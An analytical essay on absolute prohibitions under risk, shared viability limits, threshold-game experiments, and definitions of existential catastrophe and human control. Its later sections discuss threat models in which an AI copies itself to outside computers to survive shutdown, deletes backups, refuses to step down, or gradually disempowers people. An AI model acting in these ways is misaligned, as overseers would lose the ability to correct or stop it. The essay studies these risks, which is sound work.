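No benefit can justify violating an absolute prohibition, but the prohibition still needs a rule for acts that only might be forbidden. Huemer (2010) considers three such rules in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. The first bans every act with any chance of being forbidden, which rules out almost everything. The second bans only acts that are certain to be forbidden, so it rules out almost nothing. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a ban on any act with more than a 1 percent chance of being forbidden.

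*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) showed that probability thresholds are flawed because they can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and shooting a skier would save that skier's ten victims. Killing a deliberate attacker is allowed but killing an innocent person never is, and the shooter doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose the rule forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person is above a threshold. If each skier's chance of being innocent is just below the threshold, the rule allows each shot. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so the rule forbids shooting both.

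Over many acts, the total risk can far exceed the limit on each one. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Every payment is within a 1 percent limit, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

One reply is that the rule applies to each choice separately. Tarsney defends this view in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, noting that deontological theories typically forbid telling a lie even to prevent five later lies of one's own. They don't add up violations, so they have no total to limit. The view has an odd consequence, which Tarsney accepts as a drawback. The rule forbids hitting both skiers with one bullet if that is the only available shot, but allows the same shot if the shooter could also shoot them separately. This may be tolerable in a theory about what makes an individual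 act wrong, but judging choices separately doesn't help prevent catastrophe, because the 63 percent risk remains.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, base the constraint on individual people. They consider each skier's chance of being innocent separately, because there is no combined person whom the two shots would wrong. Huemer objects that a limit on the risk to each person can favour the worse act. With a limit of 10 percent, a soldier could not shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent, but could destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million innocent people, because each resident would face only a 10 percent risk. The individualist reply also fails for a global catastrophe, because all 200 acts endanger the same people and each person's risk is therefore also 63 percent.

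Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, one with probability p counts with weight p × W. This handles long series of acts sensibly, but it also lets a large enough benefit justify any risk, which absolute rules were meant to prevent.

The remaining reply is to limit the total risk of the series. With a 5 percent limit, the agent could make ten of the 200 payments, for a total risk of about 4.9 percent, but not an eleventh, even though it is identical to the first. Huemer thinks this leads to absurd results, because the rule would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. Even a court that convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials.

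That is a strong objection to an absolute ban on punishing innocent people, but a weaker one to a limit on catastrophic risk. A society can survive a wrongful conviction and try to improve its courts, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave nobody able to improve anything. A stochastic viability kernel also limits total risk. The rule is consistent if the state includes the risk already taken, because the eleventh payment then starts from a different state than the first.

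Someone then has to decide whose acts count towards the total. Huemer notes that if other people's acts count, someone may be forbidden to act today because of a risk a stranger took yesterday. If they don't count, two juries with the same evidence may need different standards of proof because one has convicted before. The problem is worse for an AI agent because its owner can copy it. If 200 copies each make one payment, every copy stays well within a 5 percent limit, but the combined chance of disaster is still 63 percent.

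## A threshold that several actors can cross together

If three actors share a total limit of 10 and each has an individual limit of 4, together they can reach 12 without any of them exceeding its own limit. The 200 copies of a payment agent exceeded a limit on risk in the same way. The region to avoid is defined for the group, but each actor controls only some of the actions that lead the group into it.

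### Safe together or safe alone

The guaranteed viability kernel is the set of states from which one actor can keep the system safe whatever the others do. Liniger and Lygeros call it the *discriminating kernel* if that actor sees the others' current move before choosing its own, and the *leadership kernel* if it does not.

Suppose the three actors are power stations on one line. The line burns out if they supply more than 10 units in total, and the town goes dark if they supply fewer than 8. Each station can supply from 0 to 4 whole units. The first station can choose any of these amounts in each round, but the other two can each change their output by at most 1 unit per round. An acceptable total needs at least 4 units from those two, because the first station can add only 4. The table shows which levels of their combined output are safe, depending on the question:

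| Question | One round ahead | Two rounds | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can all three stay safe together? | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Can the first station keep the town safe if it sees the others' move first? | 6 to 8 | 8 | none |
| Can it do so without seeing their move? | 8 | none | none |

If the other two stations supply 3 units each, their total may fall to 4 or rise to 8 in the next round. If the first station sees this change before choosing, it can add 4 units after a fall or 2 after a rise. If it has to choose before seeing the change, any amount it picks will fail in one of the two cases.

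The questions differ only in how they use "some" and "every". Here u is the first station's choice and v is the other stations' choices. The first row requires some u and some v that together keep the town safe. The second requires that for every v, there is some u that keeps the town safe. The third requires one u that keeps the town safe for every v.

Seeing the others' move helps here because the first station can supply too little as well as too much. If the only danger were supplying too much, its safest choice would always be to cut its output to zero, and both versions of the guaranteed kernel would be the same.

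Both versions are empty from the third round on, because the other two stations may drift down to zero and the first can't supply the town alone. But if the others promise to supply at least 2 units each, the first station can keep the town safe forever, provided it sees their moves. If they promise at least 3 each, it can do so without seeing their moves, by supplying 2 units in every round.

A guaranteed kernel has to assume a range of behavior for the other actors that covers everything they may do. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) splits a system into two parts and treats the state of one part as a disturbance to the other. The resulting kernel leaves out some safe states but includes no unsafe ones, as long as the assumed disturbances cover everything the first part can do within its own safe region.

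### One lake, four models

Actors who want to stay safe together may still disagree about how the system works. In *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2023) imagine a committee of farmers, local politicians and tourism managers for Lake Bourget in France. The members agree on the acceptable states and the available measures, but each has a different model of phosphorus in the lake.

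The members share a single control, the speed at which the committee raises or lowers the phosphorus inflow, and the committee considers only settings that every member accepts. It therefore acts as a single manager, and the worst-case assumption is about the lake, not the other members.

The compromise of staying where all the members' own kernels overlap can fail, because members who agree on an action today may find no action acceptable to all of them tomorrow. Alvarez and colleagues show this with a simpler committee, a mayor and a farmers' representative. At one point on the edge of the mayor's kernel, the mayor believes that only the fastest possible cut can keep the lake acceptable, and the farmers' representative accepts that cut too. But under the mayor's model, the cut takes the lake out of the farmers' kernel, to a state the farmers' representative considers beyond saving.

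The guaranteed kernel avoids this by treating every member's model as a possible disturbance. In the Lake Bourget example, one member trusts the published parameters, two allow a range for one parameter each, and the fourth uses a different formula for recycling from the sediment. Alvarez and colleagues combine these in one equation whose uncertain terms cover all four views. They run Saint-Pierre's algorithm on it, which keeps a state only if some control setting is safe under every combination of those terms. The members have to give their models to a trusted third party, which could be a computer program, but they needn't reveal them to each other.

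Farming requires an inflow of at least 25 tonnes a year, and the committee can lower the inflow by at most about 5.7 tonnes from one year to the next. As in Martin's lake model, the committee may change the inflow at any permitted rate until the system reaches the edge of the kernel, where it must cut the inflow as fast as it can. If the inflow is already at the farmers' minimum, the committee may only hold or raise it.

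This worst-case approach can be too strict. The combined equation includes mixtures of parameters that no member believes in, and these may shrink the kernel. A small extra disagreement can also empty it. Under a tighter phosphorus limit, the kernel disappeared when Alvarez and colleagues let one more parameter vary between 26 and 27. The committee would then have to accept a looser limit, find new measures or narrow its range of models.

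The model uses a real lake but invented disagreements within the committee, and it assumes that everyone carries out the committee's decisions. Alvarez and colleagues mention an earlier study of two fishing fleets in which the overlap of the two kernels was safe only if both fleets changed their effort at the same time when necessary. A model with a single control assumes that level of cooperation.

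### After the first loss

A single desired set also doesn't show which member of a group fails. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) divides the starting states of a system by which agents survive and the order in which the others die. Its "agents" are organisms that follow fixed equations and make no choices.

All the agents are alive in the overlap of their individual viability regions. When one dies, its variables leave the model and the survivors continue under new equations. With three agents, there are eight combinations of living and dead, each with its own map. McShaffrey and Beer find the boundaries on these maps by working backward from critical points. An *ordering manifold* separates states by which agent dies first. A *collapse manifold* separates states by whether at least one survivor can live on after the first death.

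In the power example, suppose the first station supplies 2 units and the others 4 each. If the first station breaks down, the other two still supply 8 units, which is just enough. If one of the others breaks down, only 6 units remain, and the town loses power at least until the first station raises its output. A rule that counts any breakdown as a failure of the group treats the two cases the same.

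McShaffrey and Beer worked out complete maps for models of cells, including two coupled cell networks. Their method doesn't model choices, so it shows what happens by default. It would have to include the actions available to the survivors before it could show which losses they can prevent.

### Why a known threshold helps

Actors who can stay safe together may still fail to do so if safety requires sacrifices that each hopes the others will make. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students in groups of ten.

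Each student had €11 to spend and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20, which ensured that nobody ended up owing money. The students first proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding, and then bought chips once.

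When the threshold is known to be 150, buying 15 chips each leaves every student with €32.50, while buying none leaves everyone with €16. If the others buy their 15, a student who skips the five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15.25, so buying is the best choice. If the others don't buy, buying is useless, because one student can buy only 20 chips. This is a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, and the students need enough trust to settle on the better one.

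Now suppose a computer draws the threshold after the purchases, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. Only 200 chips guarantee safety. If everyone buys 20, each student ends up with €30. But a student who skips the ten expensive chips saves €10 and gives up only €0.50 in returns. Skipping them also adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an average cost of €1.50. The student therefore gains €8 on average, and everyone has the same incentive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each student does better by skipping the expensive chips, although all would be better off if everyone bought them than if no one did.

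The dividing line between the two problems follows from the price of a chip. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of W chips, one more chip lowers the risk by 1/W, which is worth 15/W euros to the buyer. Buying is worthwhile as long as:

15/W ≥ 0.95, or W ≤ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg tested five versions, with ten groups in each:

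| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the second version had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the last three versions, catastrophe was certain for every group except one, which had a 7 percent chance of avoiding it. Behaviour therefore changed sharply between ranges of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts.

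Barrett and Dannenberg had already compared a known threshold with an uncertain one in a 2012 experiment, also with groups of ten. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports that when the threshold was uncertain, average purchases in that experiment fell from about 151 chips to 77, and the success rate from 80 percent to 10 percent or less. Uncertainty about how much the students would lose had no such effect.

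The dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and even the widest range would be inside it. A bad enough catastrophe could therefore make cooperation worthwhile for every actor despite great uncertainty. This assumes that each actor would suffer the loss, takes it seriously and expects the others to do their part.

### Exceptions to the pattern

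Carlsson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Vienna and found no significant effect of uncertainty about the threshold. Groups of ten reached a known threshold of 150 in 60 percent of cases. Their average chance of success was 50 percent when they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and 74 percent when they knew it was between 140 and 160.

Carlsson and colleagues present both results as departures from the earlier findings, but only the result for the widest range conflicts with the theory. Expensive contributions cost €0.50 in their version instead of €1, which moves the dividing line to 15/0.45, or about 33. A range of 20 is below that line, so cooperation is a stable outcome there. Carlsson and colleagues point out that their students mostly kept their pledges. They also suggest that Barrett and Dannenberg's five practice rounds, which let students see how others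 behaved, may have made a difference.

In another version of their experiment, the group was safe only if every member contributed a minimum amount. When everyone knew that the minimum was 15, nine of ten groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the average chance of success was 15 percent, although average contributions hardly changed. Five percent of the students gave nothing, and nobody could make up for them. If each member of a group of ten has a 5 percent chance of giving nothing, about 40 percent of groups will contain at least one such member.

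Studies of shared resources are less discouraging. Rocha (2019) found that people in a fishing game generally fished less when they faced a possible threshold, even an uncertain one. That result doesn't separate fish caught before the threshold was crossed from fish caught after it, though the two catches can have very different consequences. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* reports that groups cooperated about equally well whether they knew only that a threshold existed or also knew its range, so partial information about its location may help little.

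### A warning halfway through

Governments and companies usually act repeatedly and can watch each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, let groups of six play for ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of the money they had left. Some groups received an unexpected warning after five rounds that narrowed the range:

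| What the group knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

Uncertainty hurt cooperation less than in the single-round game. Groups without a warning gave about $101 on average, although purely self-interested players would be expected to give about $11. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Groups that received it also succeeded more often, but with only ten groups per version, that difference could be due to chance.

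After the narrow warning, $22 per player would have made a group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. The average group gave $124, close to the middle of the range, where the chance of catastrophe is still about one in three. To stay out of a region with an uncertain edge, people have to aim for the far end of the range. Most of these groups didn't, even though it would have cost the average group only about $1 more per player.

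*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment, with 750 people in groups of five, on what happens when a warning also reveals that catastrophe is closer than expected. Each player had 40 tokens. Every group reached a known threshold of 100, but only 64 percent reached a known threshold of 150. Knowing the threshold is evidently not enough when reaching it takes too many tokens. At 150, a player who contributes a fair share keeps 10 tokens, while a player who gives nothing to a failing group keeps 4. At 100, the first player keeps 20 and the second still keeps 4.

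Other groups first believed that the threshold lay between 50 and 150, then learned that it lay between 135 and 165 or between 145 and 155. They gave much more after the warning, but only 28 percent of the groups given the wider range and 36 percent of those given the narrower one reached 150. Among groups that knew from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28 percent reached 150.

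For some groups, such a warning could come too late. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that has given fewer than 50 by halfway can no longer reach 150, and it passes this point of no return before anyone knows where the threshold is.

### Who entered the region?

When three actors use 4 units each and exceed a limit of 10, it is hard to say which of them caused the breach. Under a common test, a person's action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one of the three had used 2 units instead, the total would have been 10, so each of them caused the breach. But if each uses 6, the total would still have been 12 had one of them used nothing, so by the same test none of them caused the breach, even though each used more than before.

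Blaming the last to act is also unsatisfactory. If the three act in turn, the total goes from 4 to 8 to 12, and only the third crosses the limit, though it does exactly what the others did. The third may deserve more blame if it could see that only 2 units were left. But if everyone knew that the third would use 4 units regardless, the second had already made the breach unavoidable. Which actor crossed the point of no return therefore depends on which actors are assumed to still have a choice.

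An uncertain threshold makes responsibility easier to divide. In the version of Barrett and Dannenberg's game where the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, each missing chip within that range adds one percentage point to the risk. A student who skips ten chips can be held responsible for ten points. This gradual increase in risk also gives the student an incentive to skip them, because the student bears only a tenth of the loss from the added risk.

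Responsibility is clearest for an actor that starts inside its guaranteed kernel. It has a choice that keeps the system safe whatever the others do, so if it chooses something else and the system crosses the threshold, it can't blame them.

### Dividing the limit

The actors in the opening example could respect their limit of 10 in several ways:

| Rule | What each may use | What each must know | Main cost |
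|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 3⅓ | Its own use | Forbids 5 + 1 + 1, although the total is only 7 |
| Joint limit | Whatever is left of the 10 | Everyone's use at that moment | Two actors who both see 7 in use may each add 3 |
| Worst-case assumption | 2, in case the others use 4 each | The others' personal limits | Leaves 4 of the 10 unused |

Fixed shares are easy to check and make it clear who broke the rule. They work best when the limit is known and stable. If the limit is uncertain and the shares are based on its average value, the true limit may be lower, and the group can cross it even when every actor keeps to its share. Everyone's share must also shrink when new actors join, including new copies of an AI agent.

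A joint limit makes better use of the room below the threshold and lets some actors compensate for others. But someone has to track the total and reserve each amount before an actor uses it, or simultaneous actions can exceed the limit. A joint limit also invites free-riding. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* reports an experiment with groups of six in which free-riders overloaded the players who did contribute.

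Under the worst-case assumption, each actor has to trust the others only to keep to their personal limits, but the assumption becomes impossible to apply as the group grows. With a fourth actor, the other three could use 12 units together, so even an actor that used nothing couldn't guarantee safety. The guaranteed region would be empty, even though the group could easily stay safe together.

Penalties can make a joint limit easier to keep. In the game with a range of 100 to 200, a student gains €0.80 on average by skipping an expensive chip, so a larger fine per skipped chip would make buying the better choice. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that protecting the climate requires such enforcement while its thresholds remain so uncertain. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which uses trade restrictions to enforce cooperation.

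## Human control over the future

The players in the threshold games could lose most of their money, but they could still decide what to do next. Some catastrophes would take that ability away from everyone. Humanity might die out, or survive under rulers or AI systems that nobody could ever remove. An AI agent should clearly never cause such an outcome, but how to define the region it must avoid is much less clear.

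Philosophers have worked on nearly the same problem, which they call *existential catastrophe*. They ran into several of the same difficulties, though they didn't use viability theory.

### Two dictatorships and three definitions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, test three definitions on two imaginary regimes. The first regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. The second is similar, except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping one day.

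| An existential catastrophe is | Regime with no escape | Regime with a slight chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| The end of our descendants' existence | The eruption | None, unless humanity dies out |
| Premature extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential (Nick Bostrom's definition) | The takeover | Unclear |
| The loss of a large fraction of expected value | The takeover | The takeover, and again if the chance of escape disappears |

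The extinction definition is the easiest to understand, but it places the catastrophe too late. Most of the damage came with the takeover, after which some disaster was bound to cause human extinction eventually. In the six-state system, the regime is D and extinction is F. An agent forbidden only to cause extinction could help set up the regime without breaking its rule.

Bostrom's definition moves the boundary back to the takeover, much as the irrecoverable set includes D. The second regime is harder to classify. If its takeover doesn't count as a catastrophe, the definition leaves out something people should avoid for exactly the same reasons. If it does count and humanity later escapes, a loss classified as permanent was only temporary.

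The irrecoverable set has the same weakness, because a state falls outside it if even one narrow escape route remains. An agent that avoided only this set could install a world dictatorship as long as it left one way to end it.

Requiring a minimum probability of return helps, but the result then depends heavily on the time span. If the regime has a 1 percent chance of falling in each century, its chance of falling is about 10 percent within 1,000 years and about 63 percent within 10,000 years. Over unlimited time, it is certain to fall. A rule that required only that humanity eventually escape would therefore allow 10,000 years of tyranny.

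Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the third definition because it doesn't treat potential as something humanity either has or lacks. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 percent. The takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 1. If escape then becomes impossible, expected value falls to 0. Both events are catastrophes because each destroys all or nearly all of the remaining expected value, although the first destroys 99 times as much. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an *existential eucatastrophe*.

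This definition handles the slight chance of escape well, but it describes a fall in value rather than a region. Whether a state is in a region doesn't depend on how the system got there. Under this definition, however, reaching a state with an expected value of 30 is a catastrophe for a world that started at 100 and a eucatastrophe for a world that started at 1. The definition can also miss a slow decline. If ten events in a row each remove a fifth of the remaining expected value, only about 11 percent is left, though no single event removed a large fraction.

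One could define a region by fixing a level, such as half of today's expected value, and forbidding every state below it. That would cover the slow decline too, but it would also forbid some disasters that end. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them tortured throughout their lives, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value is as large as in extinction, but the world recovers. Greaves suggests adding a condition of permanence if one wants to exclude such cases from the definition. Nobody would want a rule for an agent to allow them, though, so the rule again needs one limit for severity and another for irreversibility.

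### Which probabilities to use

An expected value requires probabilities, and Greaves shows that the choice between kinds of probability can change what counts as a catastrophe. In her example of *secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world and people organise a resistance. Powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this until the public finds out.

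Suppose the public had given the resistance a 90 percent chance of success. If a free future is still worth 100, the discovery lowers the expected value from 90 to 0. If a catastrophe is any event that makes the future look much worse once people learn of it, the discovery is a catastrophe. This seems wrong, since the discovery only revealed a loss that had already happened. The definition would also make a bad rule, because an agent that found the proof and judged catastrophes by the public's probabilities would have to keep the proof secret.

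Greaves avoids this with an operation called *imaging*, which evaluates how good the future would be if the event happened, changing only what the event itself would cause. Publishing a leaked document doesn't make a dictatorship permanent, so it isn't a catastrophe, but the takeover still is.

The alternative is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The chances given by fundamental physics won't work, because if its laws are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1. Greaves instead considers chances at the level of everyday description, where a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads and the Cuban Missile Crisis carried a real risk of nuclear war. By that standard, the takeover destroyed the chance of recovery at once, whether or not anyone noticed. But there are many levels of description, from chemistry to politics, and it isn't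 obvious which one to use. Greaves leans slightly towards probabilities based on evidence, combined with imaging.

An agent has to choose on the evidence it has, so its rule must use probabilities based on that evidence. If the evidence is misleading, the agent can follow the rule perfectly and still enter the region.

### What "potential" means

Greaves also examines three readings of Bostrom's word "potential". It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. On that reading, a catastrophe that leaves a 1 percent chance of escape doesn't reduce humanity's potential, and even extinction might not, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. "Potential" could also mean expected value, which leads back to the third definition, or the expected value if humanity acts as well as it possibly can.

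Greaves rejects the last reading because many feared futures are catastrophes only because people won't act as well as they can. For example, a world dictatorship would be harmless if everyone, including the dictator, followed the best possible policy.

The objection applies to viability theory, where the test is also only whether good choices exist. If the people in control include the dictator, the regime counts as recoverable, because the dictator could resign. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to include the dictator's choices, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

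### When it is too late

The former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date that matters is not the day AI systems take political control. It is the day the people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might come years earlier. He gives three examples:

- A company has built a very capable AI system that nobody can make safe. It keeps the system contained, but others will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
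- Less capable systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- Tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

His purpose is practical, since a career plan that pays off in ten years is no use if the chance to help ends in five. The philosopher Toby Ord dates slow disasters in the same way. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reports his view that if our actions now all but lock in a climate disaster, the existential catastrophe could be happening now, even if the worst effects come much later.

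Zack M. Davis objected that a point of no return is a fact about the world only once someone specifies what people can do. Suppose a one-kilogram ball is falling, and the only way to keep it from hitting the ground is a net that breaks above a certain momentum. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum per second, so a net that holds 49 units can catch it during the first five seconds, and a net that holds 98 units can catch it during the first ten. The deadline can't be used to decide how strong a net to buy, because calculating the deadline requires knowing the net's strength.

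Kokotajlo answered that his date was always relative to a "we", a group whose current influence could shrink drastically. Davis replied that real influence is too complicated for this definition to pick out a date, since people who worry about AI lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, and arguably some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. If all these losses came down to one identifiable moment, that would be surprising and need an explanation. Kokotajlo responded by measuring from the influence people have today, so that the point of no return comes when most of it is gone.

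Viability theory supports Davis on the first point, because the irrecoverable set is undefined until someone specifies the controls. It also supports Kokotajlo, because once the net is given, the deadline depends on the ball and the net, not on anyone's beliefs, and it comes before the ball lands.

Davis makes the stronger argument about fading influence. Suppose the chance that people can still prevent a takeover shrinks by a tenth every year. Half of it is gone after about 7 years and nine tenths after about 22, so the date when "most" of it is gone could vary by 15 years depending on the cutoff. Measuring from today's influence makes this worse, because the starting point moves each time someone repeats the calculation. With a nine-tenths cutoff, the point of no return will always be 22 years away, even as the chance of preventing the takeover falls towards zero. The calculation needs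 a fixed starting date and a fixed cutoff.

A sharp date is still possible. The irreversible lake has a definite threshold because its pollution reinforces itself. A similar feedback in society would explain a sharp date in the way Davis asks for.

### Whose choices count

For the regime with no escape, the answer changes with the list of people at the controls:

| Who holds the controls | Can the world get out of the regime? |
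|---|---|
| One ordinary citizen | No, but that citizen couldn't steer the world before the takeover either |
| All citizens, acting together | Only if mass disobedience can still work |
| All citizens and the dictator | Yes, because the dictator can resign |

Kokotajlo's "we" is a small group, and in all three of his examples other people obstruct it, whether rival developers, political opponents or voters who won't listen. Humanity as a whole could still recover from these situations, since the rivals could stop and the opponents could change their minds. His date is therefore a deadline for that group, and humanity's may be later.

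But treating humanity as a single actor overestimates its ability to recover. Groups that could stay safe by cooperating often fail to, as the threshold experiments showed. A united humanity could recover from some states that existing governments and institutions could not. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe should forbid those states too, even though this makes the boundary depend on a forecast of how people will behave.

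A definition of *human* control should count only people's actions as controls and treat the AI system's likely response as part of the dynamics. If an AI system runs a country but would step down on request, people can still steer the future by asking it to. If it would refuse, its ability to step down gives them no control.

### Which futures are acceptable

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes that people often confuse. In extinction, no humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild enough of civilisation for a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and rich, but they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it.

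Whoever defines the desired set K has to decide whether each of these outcomes belongs in it. A prosperous but powerless humanity is inside K if K requires only that people live comfortably, but outside it if K requires that they have influence. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that this is partly a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The meaning of "humanity" is also open to interpretation, and according to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. On that view, a future run by machines that are moral agents might be acceptable, although people would no longer control it.

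Preserving human control over the future can also conflict with good outcomes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. These institutions could enforce reverence for one religion, but they could also ban weapons of mass destruction or guarantee that society makes its decisions democratically. A permanent ban takes a choice away from every later generation, so a rule that an agent must never reduce humanity's control over the future would forbid it, just as a rule against entering any state that has no exit would forbid entering a safe one.

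Another difficulty is who sets K over time. If today's generation fixes it forever, that is itself a lock-in. If later generations can revise it, AI systems that shape culture and opinion may influence their revisions. People might come to see their own powerlessness as normal and expand K to include it. Requiring that people keep the ability to revise K would partly solve this, but they would still have to judge whether a particular change of mind was their own.

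### When the agent gains new powers

An open-ended agent that gains a new power may or may not use it on behalf of the people it works for.

Suppose a company's agent can delete live files but can't touch the backups. If it deletes something at night, an employee restores it in the morning. The company then gives the agent access to the backups, so it can repair mistakes within minutes, including some that would have become permanent before anyone arrived. But it can also delete both the files and the backups, which no employee could repair. The new access makes more states recoverable if the company can rely on the agent, but fewer if the company has to be safe whatever the agent does. An AI system that could design both vaccines and viruses would have the same two effects on a much larger scale.

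So there should be two maps, one that counts the agent's new action as a control and one that counts it as a disturbance. The difference between them shows how much now depends on the agent's behaviour.

New powers also create new kinds of state. Suppose a rule treats "all agents switched off" as acceptable. Once an agent can copy itself to outside computers, that description fits both a situation where no copy is left and one where a copy is still running elsewhere. The rule doesn't distinguish between them, and nobody has decided whether the second is in K. Treating every new kind of state as unacceptable would prevent the agent from doing anything new, while treating them all as acceptable would miss the dangers that the new power brings.

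Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to limit the growth of an agent's powers directly. They propose three boundaries:

1. AI systems have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
2. They have no direct control over critical resources such as weapons, computing clusters and capital accounts.
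3. They can't expand their own permissions, abilities or connections faster than a set rate without outside approval.

Shu and Wei measure a system's control by multiplying the number of decisions it makes, their average impact, how widely they spread, and the share that takes effect without real outside review. Their main theorem is that if the three boundaries hold, a human institution will always have more control than any AI system.

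The proof is weaker than that. Limiting how fast an agent's authority grows doesn't limit the total. Under a limit of 1 unit a year, authority that starts at 10 units can reach 100 in 90 years. For the decisions that matter most, the theorem follows because the first two boundaries already reserve them for people, so the conclusion largely repeats the assumption.

The third boundary is still useful if the permitted rate is zero. Every expansion of the agent's power then needs approval, so people can revise the forbidden region before the agent receives the new power. They have to predict what it could do with that power, which is hard, but easier than predicting everything it might ever acquire.

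### Losing control by reasonable steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of the future without any AI system trying to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. Workers' pay makes up about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments will come under pressure to use them, and the need for people will decline.

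Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment may be hard to notice because output grows and public services may improve.

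Attempts to correct one system can weaken another. If AI systems take most of the jobs, a government might tax their profits and pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost income, but citizens then depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. A self-reinforcing process like this could produce a sharp boundary, but nobody knows where it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues list finding the critical thresholds as a research priority.

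A small example shows how such a boundary could arise. Suppose a government has ten departments and replaces their staff with AI systems one department at a time. It can restaff a department only with help from experienced people in three others. After seven replacements, three departments still have human staff, so the government can restaff any of the other seven. After the eighth, only two do, and it can never restaff the rest. The eighth replacement is the point of no return, although it looks exactly like the first seven and may improve services just as much.

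Shu and Wei's first boundary wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to single decisions that are hard to reverse, and each of the first seven replacements is easy to reverse. Shu and Wei do describe how the process might go. An organisation automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions. Each step brings a clear gain, while the loss of control is hard to see. Meanwhile, the organisation cuts staff and lets its manual procedures decay.

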